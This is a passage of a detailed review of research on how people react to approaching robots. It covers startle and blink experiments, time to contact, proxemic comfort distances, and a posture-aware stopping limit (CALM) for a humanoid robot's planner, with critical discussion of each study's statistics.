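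Another 20 people faced towers to the left and right. Arrows enlarged the blink if they came from the side of the stimulated hand and their path passed through that hand. Arrows from the opposite tower also flew at the face but had no measurable effect. General alarm doesn't easily explain this difference, because it should have enlarged the blink in both cases. The geometric model could account for the results if it assumed that the arrows changed the direction in which people expected the threat at the wrist to move. Without that assumption, it clearly failed to account for them.

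The result is fragile, since each comparison between arrows and no arrows only just reached statistical significance. In the experiment with two sides, only 31% of the people tested blinked reliably enough to take part, and Somervail and colleagues suggest that the virtual-reality headset may have acted as a protective screen. If so, safety goggles might also reduce blinking at robots. The researchers did not vary the speed, size or meaning of the arrows, so nobody knows whether a slowly moving tray of drinks would have the same effect.

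Fossataro, Sambo and colleagues (2016) found in *Interpersonal interactions and empathy modulate perception of threat and defensive responses* that the blink grew when another person's hand brought the threat near the face, though less than when the volunteer's own hand did. The experiment doesn't settle whether a robot's hand would have a smaller effect still, because it is less familiar as a source of touch, or a larger one, because people trust it less.

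### Looming and time to contact

An approaching object looms: its image grows, and so does any sound it makes. Time to contact measures how soon it will arrive:

time to contact = distance / closing speed

A robot 1 metre away that approaches at 0.4 metres per second has a time to contact of 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 seconds. An arm 0.25 metres away that approaches at 1 metre per second has a time to contact of 0.25 / 1 = 0.25 seconds.

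A person who has 2.5 seconds can look up, recognise the robot and step aside, but in a quarter of a second they can blink and perhaps start to duck, with almost no time to choose what to do. In *Semantic processing and individual suggestibility modulate motor preparation and perceived distance* (Barumerli, Geronazzo and Cesari, 2026), people raised their arms at a cue they were waiting for, and their back muscles took about 180 ms just to become active. That would leave 70 ms of the quarter-second for the movement itself. With the same delay and braking as the robot in the earlier stopping example, the robot arm would halt only 5 centimetres from the person.

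Time to contact alone is not enough to predict how someone will react. A gripper 10 centimetres from someone's cheek and moving toward it at 4 centimetres per second also has 2.5 seconds to go, but the blink experiments give good reason to expect a different reaction. The formula also assumes a constant speed and a path that ends at the body. A robot programmed to stop half a metre away will never make contact, but the person in front of it may not know that it will stop.

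People also misjudge how soon a threat will reach them. *Cynophobic Fear Adaptively Extends Peri-Personal Space*, a study on fear of dogs, cites experiments in which people expected looming snakes, spiders and angry faces to reach them sooner than they would, compared with butterflies, rabbits and neutral faces. The error was larger in people who feared the animal. If the same is true of robots, a frightened person will feel they have less time than the 2.5 seconds the robot has calculated.

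In the arm-raising experiment by Barumerli and colleagues, 33 people heard looming sounds through headphones. The sounds seemed to start 2.8 metres away, approach at 0.7 metres per second and stop between 0.7 and 0.3 metres from the head, 1 to 0.43 seconds before they would have reached it. The volunteers raised their arms as soon as the sound stopped, and the researchers recorded when the back muscles tightened to steady the body. For plain noise, those muscles tightened about 18 ms sooner after the nearest stop than after the furthest. They tightened 11 ms later for applause than for noise, and 16 ms later for a dentist's drill, apparently because people needed time to process what the sounds meant.

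These effects are consistent but small, and they concern how ready people are to make a deliberate movement. The researchers chose the approach speed partly to avoid startling anyone. Loudness was the only cue to a sound's distance, so the experiment can't show that distance matters apart from volume. People who described themselves as prone to strong bodily reactions responded more slowly. The researchers interpret this as a kind of freezing, but a delay of about 16 ms is weak evidence for that.

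### From a wrist shock to a robot

The structure of this work is probably the safest part for a robot planner to borrow. The blink experiments support a graded field around a person, in which the expected reaction rises smoothly as the robot gets closer and is higher when the robot is heading for the face than when it is moving past or away. Many robots instead divide that space into allowed and forbidden positions. A planner could give each part of the body its own version of *S* = *aP* + *b* and replace the random directions with the paths that a person watching the robot might expect it to take. Bufacchi and colleagues argue that their approach extends to any body part, defensive response or stimulus for which the model's assumptions hold.

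Other experiments support separate fields for separate body parts. *Peripersonal Space and Bodily Self-Consciousness* (Rabellino, Frewen and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies that put the average extent of the space near the body at 45 centimetres for the hands, 59 for the face and 72 for the trunk. The space around the trunk extended 65–100 centimetres when people stood and about 166 when they walked. If this difference carries over to defensive reactions, a robot should leave more room around someone walking than around someone waiting at a crossing.

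But those distances come from experiments on how quickly people notice a touch while a sound approaches, and they don't mark where people begin to flinch. *Computational models of peripersonal space representation*, a review, lists several definitions of the space, including the region within reach, a defensive zone and a mechanism for predicting contact. A planner that combines distances from one kind of experiment with reactions from another could easily be wrong about both.

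The numbers in the blink model transfer even less well. In a blink experiment, the shock triggers the reflex and the hand's position only changes the size of the blink. A robot that approaches quietly delivers no shock, so the constant *b*, the blink to a shock that has no chance of hitting the face, might be zero, and *a* could be anything. Without a sudden trigger there may be no reflex, only the slower cortical defence that Graziano describes. The blink map may be most relevant when something abrupt happens close to a person, such as a gripper snapping shut near their face.

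People also have to see or hear a robot to know where it is, whereas they know where their own hand is without looking. Closing their eyes doesn't change how the hand's position affects the blink. The model treats the threat as a single point, but a humanoid has a torso, two arms and a head that can all move at once. In the six experiments behind the model, the hand was never more than about 60 centimetres from the face, and most of the volunteers were in their twenties, sitting in a laboratory and expecting a shock. The blink recordings also don't capture the more dangerous movements of the head, arms and trunk.

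Fitting the model to robots would therefore mean sending real robots towards people while recording their eyelid and neck muscles and filming their head and arm movements. Researchers could keep the time to contact constant and vary the distance by comparing a robot 1 metre away moving at 0.4 metres per second with the same robot half a metre away moving at 0.2 metres per second. If people reacted more strongly to the closer robot, a planner would need to account for distance separately. The researchers would also need many volunteers, because the reaction to the first approach matters most in a street, and each person can give that only once.

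## How close people let a wheeled robot come

Roboticists have been driving robots towards people for two decades, mostly to find out where people feel comfortable and seldom to see whether they flinch. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 114 papers on whether people feel safe around robots, cars and drones, and only nine of them dealt with surprise. Of the 13 papers on mobile robots, ten dealt with comfort and one with surprise.

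The usual measure is stopping distance, the distance at which a person chooses to halt an approaching robot. It is easy to collect and use in a planner, but it comes from a research tradition unrelated to reflexes.

### Hall's zones

In 1966 the American anthropologist Edward Hall, in *The Hidden Dimension*, popularised proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another. He divided the space around a person into zones, with limits at 18 inches, 4 feet and 12 feet. Roboticists usually round these to metres and often split the nearest zone in two:

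| Zone | Distance | Who normally comes this close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close intimate | 0–0.15 m | Lovers or close friends, touching |
| Intimate | 0.15–0.45 m | Lovers or close friends |
| Personal | 0.45–1.2 m | Friends in conversation |
| Social | 1.2–3.6 m | Acquaintances and strangers in conversation |
| Public | Over 3.6 m | An audience, for a speaker |

Hall's distances are rough estimates. He worked mainly from a small group of his own friends, upper-middle-class professionals in the eastern United States, and judged the distances by eye. He didn't mean them as strict limits, and he expected them to vary between cultures. They did vary in a 2017 survey, where people in Romania preferred strangers to stay more than 120 centimetres away, while people in Argentina were content with less than 90.

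Hall built on the work of Heini Hediger, a Zurich animal psychologist who described several distances that animals keep. Flight distance is how close an enemy can come before the animal flees, about six feet for a wall lizard and up to 500 yards for an antelope. Personal distance is the usual spacing between members of the same species. Roboticists adopted the human version of personal distance, although flight distance seems more relevant to a person who recoils from a machine. Hall thought that people, as self-domesticated animals, had lost only part of the flight reaction.

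### The stop-the-robot method

*The Influence of Subjects' Personality Traits on Personal Spatial Zones* (Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people keep the same distances from a robot as from each other. The robot was a PeopleBot, a commercial wheeled model 1.1 metres tall whose only humanlike feature was a lifting arm with a hook on the end. The 28 volunteers, half of them women, were staff and students at the University of Hertfordshire in England.

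To get used to the robot, each volunteer first spent five to ten minutes filling in questionnaires in a mock living room while two hidden operators drove it around by remote control. The experimenter then asked the volunteer to walk towards the stationary robot as far as felt comfortable, then to go as close as physically possible, and then to move back to a comfortable distance. Everyone did this twice, and the researchers averaged the four comfortable distances.

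Next, the volunteer stood still while the robot drove straight at them at about 1 metre per second. The volunteer said "Stop" when the robot was as close as they wanted. The researchers later used the video to measure how far away the robot was when the volunteer spoke, to the nearest quarter of a metre.

About 40% of the volunteers walked to within 0.45 metres of the robot, including 11% who came within 0.15 metres. Another 39% stopped in the personal zone and 21% in the social zone. When the robot approached them, 38% let it come to 0.5 metres, the closest its anti-collision system allowed, so nobody knows where they would have stopped it. *Close Encounters*, a companion paper by Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues, reports that about 10% stopped the robot more than 1.2 metres away.

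These percentages are rough. Forty per cent of 28 people is 11, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. Measurements to the nearest quarter of a metre also can't distinguish 0.45 metres from 0.5, and the companion paper describes the same group as having come to "0.5m or less".

Walters and colleagues concluded that most people kept to human social distances, while the 40% who came very close did not see the robot as a social being. The conclusion about the 40% is plausible, since few people would stand that close to a stranger. The conclusion about the majority is weaker, because people can keep a similar distance from an object. In an older experiment, participants stopped about 51 centimetres from another person and about 56 from a headless tailor's dummy, which presumably few of them saw as a social being. Walters and colleagues also point out that people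 may have picked a convenient distance for looking at the robot, and that the scale marks on the floor may have influenced them.

The robot's speed makes the stopping distances harder to interpret. The robot usually rolled on for at least another half metre after the word "Stop", because the operators needed time to react. Anyone who noticed this on the first run may have spoken sooner on the second. The distance also depends on how long the person took to decide and speak. If that took half a second, the robot was half a metre further away when they first wanted it to stop. The robot would move only about 6 centimetres in the time a neck startle takes to begin.

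The companion paper also covers children, who had no time to get used to the robot. The experimenters uncovered a stationary PeopleBot in front of groups of about ten children and let them stand where they liked. The 131 children in the analysis stood an average of 1.73 metres away, much further than most of the adults. They copied one another to some extent, so this is weak evidence about age or familiarity. Still, it suggests that distances measured with adults who have spent ten minutes with a robot may be too short for people who have just met one.

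### Which direction the robot comes from

A person in an armchair may also care which side a robot comes from. Dautenhahn, Walters and colleagues tested this in *How May I Serve You?* (2006). A PeopleBot brought a television remote control to seated volunteers from the front, the left and the right, in varying order. About 40 people took part in front of spectators at a conference's evening event, and 15 more took part in a controlled repeat. The robot made each approach by itself, at 0.4 metres per second and then 0.25.

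Most people (80%) liked the frontal approach least. The researchers had expected them to prefer it, because they could see the robot the whole time. Overall, 59% preferred the right, 28% the left and 13% the front. On a scale where 5 meant very comfortable, the front averaged 2.43, the left 3.76 and the right 4.15. Women objected to the front less often than men did (67% against 90%).

Some people described the frontal approach as intimidating or aggressive, and one was "concerned about the robot running into me". Others objected because they had to lean forward to reach the remote control. The comfort ratings therefore reflect both a sense of threat and inconvenience, and people may have preferred the approach from the right partly because nearly all of them were right-handed.

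Eight of the 15 people in the controlled repeat said that the robot came too close when it approached from the front, and none said so for either side, although the same safety system kept it at least half a metre away in every case. A planner that keeps the same distance from a person in every direction would not account for this difference. The result resembles the blink map, in which a threat in front of the face produces a larger blink than one beside it. But the PeopleBot stayed low and moved slowly, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

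Nobody tested an approach from behind, the direction that mattered in Macau, because the chair stood against the back wall. One person disliked even the approach from the right because the robot "felt like it was behind my back". In the repeat, 40% of participants found the robot too slow and nobody found it too fast.

Dautenhahn and colleagues then used the results in a path planner, designed at LAAS-CNRS, a research laboratory in Toulouse. The planner lays three grids of costs over a map:

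- The safety grid makes positions close to the person expensive, with cheaper approaches from the side.
- The visibility grid charges more for places where the person would have to turn their head to see the robot than for places where moving their eyes is enough.
- The hidden-zone grid penalises places just behind an obstacle near the person, from which the robot could suddenly appear.

After merging the grids, the planner searches for the path with the lowest penalty. Dautenhahn and colleagues warn that a robot's sudden appearance could cause fear, a danger they call the "surprise factor". This factor is much closer to predicting a startle than a comfort rating is, and the visibility grid would have discouraged a robot from waiting behind the woman in Macau. But the hidden-zone penalties came from reasoning, since neither trial had the robot emerge from behind anything, and the planner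 had not yet run on a robot among people.

### Experience, gaze and liking

People differ a great deal in how close they let a robot come, and personality explains only some of the difference. Walters and colleagues had their 28 volunteers rate themselves on 12 traits, then grouped the traits into four factors. Only one factor was related to distance. They called it proactiveness, and it was made up mainly of impulsiveness, creativity and general activity. More proactive people stayed further from the robot, with a correlation of 0.65. Nervousness and timidity made no measurable difference.

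The correlation used the distances people chose when they walked up to the robot, which may be why it seems at odds with the idea that distance reflects fear. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, compared 30 people as they approached a robot and as it approached them. Those who were more neurotic or disliked robots wanted more space when the robot approached them. Anxious people may mind being approached more than approaching, and robots in a street often approach people.

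People who had experience with robots, or even with pets, wanted less space. When the robot's head pointed at a person's face rather than their legs, women kept a greater minimum distance and men a smaller one. The study had only 30 people, so this difference between the sexes needs to be replicated before anyone designs around it.

In a laboratory experiment, researchers made Wakamaru, a humanoid robot, likeable to some people and dislikeable to others, and varied how much it looked at them. People who disliked it moved further away when it looked at them more, but people who liked it did not. A robot can't detect whether a stranger likes it, so the cautious choice is to avoid staring at anyone it is about to approach.

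### From fixed zones to estimates

In later trials, the Hertfordshire group replaced Hall's zones with an average distance and a list of corrections. People let robots come within 57 centimetres on average. A robot with some humanlike features should stop 3 centimetres farther away, and one handing something over should stop 7 centimetres closer. A humanlike robot handing someone a cup would therefore stop at 57 + 3 − 7 = 53 centimetres. The largest correction, 13 centimetres, is for people who are unsure what to make of a robot when they first meet it.

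The group's corrections are based on the assumption that each factor acts independently, which its own data partly contradict. The corrections are also smaller than the differences between individuals. If a robot can't determine whether a correction applies, the group recommends that it keep the larger distance.

Hall's numbers survive in current work, though. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, use 0.46 and 3.7 metres as the ends of a safety index. For a robot at distance *d* that approaches at speed *v* and can brake at rate *A*, they calculate

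*x* = (*d* − 0.46 − *v*²/2*A*) / (3.7 − 0.46)

and raise *x* to a power ρ that differs between people, keeping the result between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). The term *v*²/2*A* is the robot's braking distance. Suppose a robot is 1.2 metres away, approaches at 0.5 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Then *x* is 0.19. The index is about 0.44 for a relaxed person with ρ = 0.5 and about 0.04 for a cautious one with ρ = 2.

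Pandey and colleagues fitted ρ to the ratings of 61 people in a simulated medical evacuation, in which the robot carried some of them and passed others. The people it carried felt less safe with repetition, although the researchers had expected them to feel safer. Familiarity weakens the startle reflex, so over repeated encounters a person could startle less while reporting that they feel less safe.

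The evidence for sharp boundaries is weaker. In *SensHRPS* (Kushina, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 19 people sat in front of Ameca, a stationary humanoid 187 centimetres tall, and chatted with it at fixed distances. Average comfort out of 10 was 8.3 at 2 metres, 7.7 at both 1.5 metres and 1 metre, and 7.6 at half a metre. Comfort hardly changed as people moved from Hall's social zone almost to the edge of his intimate one. But everyone started at 2 metres and moved closer, so getting used to the robot may have offset some of the discomfort.

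### Predicting the comfort of people who are walking

In most of these experiments, the person, the robot or both stayed still. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, studied encounters more like those on a pavement. In a corridor 3.2 metres wide, 32 people each walked towards an oncoming wheeled robot five times. The robot steered around them at a constant speed, which was 1.4 metres per second for some participants and 2.8 for the others. An operator controlled it, though the participants thought it was autonomous. They rated each encounter from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable).

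The researchers compared the comfort ratings with six measurements of the encounter. Projected time to collision, a version of time to contact that allows for both parties' movement, had the strongest association with comfort (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1), followed by minimum distance (0.22), robot speed (0.21) and the distance when a collision was most imminent (0.20). The sideways gap at passing and the sharpness of the robot's turn showed no reliable association. Average comfort was 4.0 at the lower speed and 3.6 at the higher one. Comfort rose steeply with minimum distance up to about half a metre and then levelled off.

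Jafari and colleagues then built three predictors, counting a rating of 4 or 5 as comfortable and anything lower as uncomfortable. The first predicts comfort if the robot stays at least 1 metre away, and the second if the projected time to collision never falls below 0.7 seconds. The third gives each of the six measurements 0, 1 or 2 points and predicts comfort if the total is at least 4. The table uses the paper's raw counts to compare these predictors with a guess that everyone is always comfortable.

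| Predictor | Correct (of 145 trials) | Uncomfortable trials caught (of 50) | Comfortable trials wrongly flagged (of 95) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum distance | 82 (56.6%) | 35 | 48 |
| Projected time to collision | 72 (49.7%) | 40 | 63 |
| All six measurements | 96 (66.2%) | 32 | 31 |
| Always guess "comfortable" | 95 (65.5%) | 0 | 0 |

The best predictor classifies only one more trial correctly than the blind guess. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the blind guess never identifies an uncomfortable person. When the combined predictor indicated comfort, 78% of people were comfortable, compared with 49% when it did not. It therefore provides some information, but not much for a robot that has to decide whether to slow down. If missing an uncomfortable person is worse than slowing down unnecessarily, the time rule might be preferable, although it also flags two-thirds of the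 comfortable encounters.

Even these results are probably too favourable. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the points and thresholds using the same trials they tested them on. Each person contributed up to five trials, so the 145 trials provide less evidence than 145 independent ones would. Most participants were young, already familiar with mobile robots and inclined to trust them. The study counted a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, as discomfort.

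Still, the finding that time matters at least as much as distance makes sense. If a person walks at 1.4 metres per second towards a robot moving at 2.8, the gap closes at 4.2 metres per second, and they are almost 3 metres apart 0.7 seconds before impact. That is outside Hall's personal zone, so a robot that used only that zone to judge distance would not yet react.

### What a comfort distance can say about a reflex

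The stop-the-robot method removes most of the conditions that produce a startle. The person watches the robot, knows it is coming and can stop it with a word. This kind of control can have a large effect, as it did when people triggered their own wrist shocks. The robot also moves smoothly, with no sudden onset. If someone blinked hard or pulled back their head, the researchers wouldn't have recorded it, because they were measuring the robot's position.

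These experiments also barely covered the space near the face that the blink studies mapped. The moving PeopleBot had to stop half a metre from the body, and at 1.1 metres tall it was well below a standing adult's eyes. The results are little help in predicting how people react to robotic limbs that reach into the space near the body, or to a humanoid that approaches with its arms extended.

Comfort and startle may also change differently with repetition. Average comfort in the corridor was 3.8 in both the first and fifth encounters, whereas the neck startle to loud tones faded quickly. The stimuli were too different for a direct comparison, but a steady comfort rating doesn't show that the reflex is steady too.

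Stopping distance could still serve as a conservative proxy for the distance at which people's bodies react. People presumably stop a robot before it alarms them, so one that stays outside their comfort distance should also be too far away to cause a reaction. This argument is reasonable for a robot that moves slowly in full view. It also suggests using the distance that satisfies the most cautious people (more than 1.2 metres for the PeopleBot) instead of the average (57 centimetres).

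Comfort distance is less useful for the encounters that matter most. A metal tray dropped 3 metres away can startle someone who would happily let a robot come within half a metre. A comfort distance measured face to face also doesn't show how someone will react when they turn round and find a robot there. Since experience with robots shortens the comfort distance, a planner that learns from regular users would move closer to everyone, including people who have never seen a robot.

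An experiment could test whether stopping distance is a good proxy for startle by measuring both in the same people. Researchers would first measure each person's stopping distance. On another day, the same robot would approach while the person read something on a phone, sometimes in view and sometimes from behind. Electrodes would record muscle activity in the eyelid and neck, and a fast camera would film the head and arms. Some approaches would stop outside the person's comfort distance and some inside it, and a few would include a clank or a sudden acceleration. Participants would have to agree beforehand to be startled without knowing when it would happen.

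The proxy would be safe to use if people almost never flinched while the robot was outside their own stopping distance, even when they had not noticed it coming. It would fail if they flinched about as often outside that distance as inside it, or if only the clank affected how often they flinched. The experiment would have to be large, because even after 100 first encounters without a flinch, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

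## A humanoid that approaches with its arms extended

In most stop-the-robot experiments, the robot keeps the same shape as it approaches, so a single distance can describe how close it is. But a humanoid can bring its hands nearly half a metre closer to someone by extending its arms, without taking a step. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) measured how people respond to this and turned the results into limits for a robot's planner. The paper came out in September 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference.

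There was already some evidence that a robot's posture matters even when it isn't reaching towards anyone. Obaid, Sandoval and colleagues (2016), in *Stop! That is Close Enough. How Body Postures Influence Human-Robot Proximity*, asked 22 people to walk up to Nao, a humanoid 58 centimetres tall. On average, the participants stopped 35 centimetres away when the robot was sitting and 50 when it was standing.

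### Four postures and two rooms

Gao and colleagues used a Booster T1, a Chinese humanoid 1.18 metres tall that weighs about 30 kilograms, slightly smaller than a G1. Its manufacturer supported the study. The robot started 3.5 metres away and walked straight towards a seated volunteer at 0.4 metres per second. Its arms either hung by its sides or reached 25, 35 or 45 centimetres in front of its torso, and stayed in that position throughout the approach.

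The 41 volunteers pressed a mouse button when the robot had come as close as they found comfortable. After one practice run, the robot approached each volunteer in all four postures in a room 2.5 metres wide and in another 5 metres wide, in random order. The volunteers rated their comfort on a seven-point scale after each approach and wore an eye tracker that recorded their pupils.

| Forward reach of the arms | Average stopping distance (narrow room) | Average stopping distance (wide room) | Comfort out of 7 (narrow, wide) |
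| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 4.1, 4.2 |
| 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 3.3, 3.8 |
| 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 3.4, 3.5 |
| 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 3.0, 2.9 |

When the robot's arms were fully extended, people stopped it an average of 36 centimetres farther away in the narrow room and 31 centimetres farther away in the wide one. They also rated their comfort more than a point lower, even though they could stop the robot wherever they liked. The extra distance apparently did not fully make up for the outstretched arms.

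Stopping distances varied more between individuals than between postures. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of roughly 48 centimetres among people in the same condition.

Room size had no detectable effect on stopping distance. People stopped the robot slightly further away in the wide room, the opposite of what we would expect if confinement made them keep it at a greater distance. Yet 36 of the 41 said they felt more constrained by the robot in the narrow room, and they rated their comfort slightly lower there. Their pupils also reached a peak about 11% wider in the narrow room, which might reflect arousal, closer attention or a difference in brightness. The two rooms had the same level of lighting, but pupils respond to the brightness of whatever a person is looking at, and a nearby wall can look brighter or darker than a distant one.

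In the wide room, pupils peaked wider when the robot's arms were down than when they were fully extended, so pupil size was not a simple measure of threat. People let the robot walk further with its arms down, so their pupils may just have had longer to widen.

### Where the hands ended up

The distances in the table run from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so they include part of the robot's body. RoboCup's *Booster T1 Basic* (2026), a specification sheet from a robot football competition, gives the robot's depth as 23 centimetres. The robot's front is therefore about 11.5 centimetres ahead of its centre, and when its arms are fully extended, its hands are about 56.5 centimetres ahead.

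When the robot stopped with its arms down, its front was on average 50 to 55 centimetres from the centre of the chair. Its hands were about 41 centimetres away when its arms were fully extended, and 30 to 33 centimetres away when they reached out 35 centimetres. So the average person let the hands come closer than the torso, and the length added by the arms is more than enough to explain the change in stopping distance. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment can't show whether people judged the distance to the torso, to the hands or to the robot as a whole.

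This comparison may understate the effect of extended arms because the volunteers' legs may have been in the way. A seated adult's knees and feet take up much of the half metre in front of the chair's centre, so a robot with lowered arms may have had little room to come closer, even if the volunteers would have let it.

### A limit that covers four people in five

An average is a poor limit for a robot, because many people want more space than the average person does. The Configuration-Aware Limit Model, or CALM, uses a quantile instead, which is the value that a chosen share of the measurements do not exceed:

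CALM*q*(*A*, *S*) = *F*⁻¹(*q*)

Here *A* is the arm posture and *S* is the room. *F*(*d*) is the share of people whose stopping distance in that condition is *d* or less, and *F*⁻¹ converts a share back into a distance. Gao and colleagues mainly use *q* = 0.8. A robot that halts at this limit comes no closer than 80% of people allow, but the other 20% would already have stopped it.

To estimate the limit, the researchers sort the measured distances and interpolate between neighbours. They combined the two rooms, which gives 82 distances per posture if none are missing. The 80% limit then lies between the 65th and 66th shortest, four-fifths of the way up. The results were:

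- 0.88 metres with the arms down
- 1.18 metres with 25 centimetres of reach
- 1.26 metres with 35 centimetres of reach
- 1.47 metres with the arms fully extended.

The distance that covers 80% of the sample grows by 59 centimetres when the arms reach out 45 centimetres, whereas the average grew by only 31 to 36. More cautious people apparently want extra space beyond the length of the arms. A designer who added only the 45 centimetres of reach to the 0.88-metre limit would get 1.33 metres, 14 centimetres too short to cover 80% of the sample.

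These limits are not precise to two decimal places. With 41 people, a limit meant to cover 80% of similar people could easily cover anywhere from about 65% to 90%. Combining the rooms gives more measurements, but they come from the same 41 people.

### Reaching a goal 1.10 metres away

Gao and colleagues then worked through an example on paper. A robot starts 3.50 metres from a seated person with its arms fully extended and wants to reach a point 1.10 metres away. At every point on the way, the estimated probability that the person would stop a robot at that distance and in that posture must be no more than 20%. They compared three plans:

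| Plan | Final distance | Highest estimated probability of a stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the arms out and use a fixed clearance of 0.88 m | 1.10 m | 0.358 |
| Keep the arms out and obey the limit for that posture | 1.47 m | 0.20 |
| Halt at 1.47 m, lower the arms and continue | 1.10 m | 0.20 |

The fixed clearance of 0.88 metres lets the robot reach its goal at 1.10 metres, but going that close with its arms extended breaks the 20% rule by a wide margin. If the robot obeys the limit for extended arms, it stops 37 centimetres short of the goal. If it then lowers its arms, the estimated probability falls from 20% to 3.9%, and rises only to 7.8% when the robot walks on to the goal.

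The planner decides whether lowering the arms is worth the trouble by minimising a cost:

*J* = |*d*f − *d*g| + 0.05 |*d*0 − *d*f| + 0.25 (if the posture changes)

where *d*0 is the starting distance, *d*f the final distance and *d*g the goal, all in metres. If the robot stays at 1.47 metres, the cost is 0.37 + 0.05 × 2.03, or about 0.47. If it lowers its arms and continues, the cost is 0 + 0.05 × 2.40 + 0.25 = 0.37, so it lowers them.

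The robot that could change posture reached ten of the 17 goals between 0.80 and 1.60 metres, while the one with a fixed posture reached three. For goals between 1.25 and 1.45 metres, the first robot left its arms up and stopped short, because the gain from lowering them did not outweigh the penalty of 0.25. The researchers chose that penalty without using any measurements of people's reactions.

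The comparison with a fixed clearance is somewhat unfair, since 0.88 metres is the limit for lowered arms. A designer who wanted one distance for every posture could choose 1.47 metres. This would obey the 20% rule but keep a robot with lowered arms farther away than necessary, so a limit that depends on posture still has an advantage.

The 20% rule also applies to each point separately. By the time the robot reaches 1.47 metres with its arms out, 20% of people would already have stopped it, even if it lowers its arms afterwards. The probability that someone stops the robot at some point in the approach is therefore at least 20%, and could be almost 28% if none of the 7.8% who object at the goal are among that first 20%. It is probably nearer 20%, because the same cautious people are likely to object both times.

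The robot would do better to lower its arms before setting off. Based on the same numbers, the estimated probability of a stop during the whole approach would then be only 7.8%. The robot would need a reason, such as carrying a tray, to keep its arms extended.

### Posture, grip and load

The main idea, that a planner can change a robot's posture as well as its path, doesn't depend on the exact limits. Gao and colleagues suggest that a robot could also turn its body or change its grasp. *Influence of Perceived Danger on Proxemics in Human-Robot Object Handovers* (Oechsner, Leusmann and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the grasp and the load both matter. In that study, 48 people adjusted the speed and stopping distance of a ceiling-mounted robot arm until they were comfortable with how it brought them kitchen objects. The fitted formulas give a speed of about 73 centimetres per second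 and a stopping distance of about 16 centimetres for a sponge, and about 66 centimetres per second and 25 centimetres for a chef's knife.

People also gave the open, empty gripper slightly more space than harmless objects, though the difference was not statistically significant. Several said it "looks a bit like it's going to choke you". A robot can easily close its gripper when it is empty.

These people accepted a much closer and faster approach than the T1 made, probably because they had asked for the object and expected to take it. A limit from one task may therefore be far too strict or too lax for another. The T1 study also tested only one speed. Earlier experiments reviewed by Oechsner and colleagues mostly found that people let a slow robot come closer than a fast one, so the CALM limits probably shouldn't be used for a robot that walks at 1 metre per second.

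The limits also apply only to approaches from the front. The CALM paper includes a drawing of the limits on all sides of a person, in which the distance behind is half the distance in front. Gao and colleagues took those proportions from an older model and included them only for illustration. A planner that used them would let a robot with lowered arms stand 44 centimetres behind someone, which would be a mistake given what happened in Macau.

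### Watching the robot with a finger on the button

The volunteers were 18 to 44 years old, with an average age under 25, and came mostly from a university. Two-thirds had never interacted directly with a physical robot, which makes the results useful for predicting how people new to robots react. But few were likely to startle because, as in the earlier stop-the-robot experiments, they were watching the robot and controlled when it stopped. They were also sitting, which makes a startle even less likely.

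Unexpected stimuli produce larger startles, according to *Myoclonus and other jerky movement disorders*, and a robot's steady approach in full view is easy to anticipate. In *Don’t worry, it won’t be fine*, people startled less during a countdown to an unpleasant sound than in a neutral condition, and more when the sound could come at any time. The countdown result is tentative because most studies find that even a predictable threat strengthens startle. If it holds, watching a robot approach steadily might also weaken the reflex.

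As with the PeopleBot, delay shortens the measured distance, because Gao and colleagues recorded it after the robot had stopped. If pressing the button, sending the command and braking took half a second in total, people decided to stop the robot when it was up to 20 centimetres further away than the table shows.

### Why pressing stop differs from flinching

A volunteer who presses the button has judged that the robot is close enough. They may be perfectly calm. Someone who flinches has made no such judgement, and may do it while the robot is still well outside the distance they would accept. The two probabilities are related by

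P(flinch) = P(flinch | press) × P(press) + P(flinch | no press) × P(no press)

where the vertical bar means "given". CALM estimates only P(press). Suppose that it is 20%, and that during a smooth approach 5% of the people who press the button flinch, along with 1% of those who don't. The overall probability of a flinch is then 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8, or 1.8%. If the robot's foot hits the floor with a bang, and 60% of the first group and 50% of the second flinch, the probability is 52%. These figures are invented, but the same 20% limit is compatible with both.

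Evidence from encounters between people suggests that preferred distance and bodily arousal are loosely related. In *The physiological correlates of interpersonal space*, Candini, Battaglia and colleagues (2021) measured skin conductance in 23 people as a stranger stood at distances from 105 down to 25 centimetres. In a separate task, the same people stopped the stranger at a comfortable distance. Those whose skin conductance rose more steeply as the stranger came closer tended to want more space, but this explained only about 19% of the differences in preferred distance. *Defensive functions provoke similar psychophysiological reactions in reaching and comfort spaces* reports that threatening stimuli, such as angry faces, increased both skin conductance and preferred distance. A robot's planner might therefore use stopping distances to estimate which postures are more arousing on average,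 but still predict an individual's arousal badly.

A button press can also come well after the first signs of alarm, so a system that learns only from the button can miss those signs. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes an incident in which someone accidentally played one robot arm's recorded movements on another arm in a tighter space. Over about forty seconds, the people present glanced at one another, shifted their bodies and made concerned noises before anyone pressed the red button.

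The eye tracker in the CALM study might have recorded one involuntary reaction, the startle blink, because it took 120 readings a second, fast enough to time a blink. But the researchers were measuring pupils, so they sensibly filled in the short gaps that blinks left in the record. This would have removed any startle blinks along with the ordinary ones. The original recordings could still be worth checking, especially since 29 of the 41 volunteers said the sound of the approach affected when they stopped the robot.

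The quantile formula would work as well on flinches as on button presses if someone measured the flinches. Other researchers have used observed startle reactions to set a robot's speed limit.

### Lowering the arms could startle someone

In the planning example, the robot stops 1.47 metres away, moves both arms and starts walking again. Gao and colleagues did not test any of these changes on people. The T1 held the same posture throughout each approach, so the 3.9% estimate comes from approaches in which its arms stayed down.

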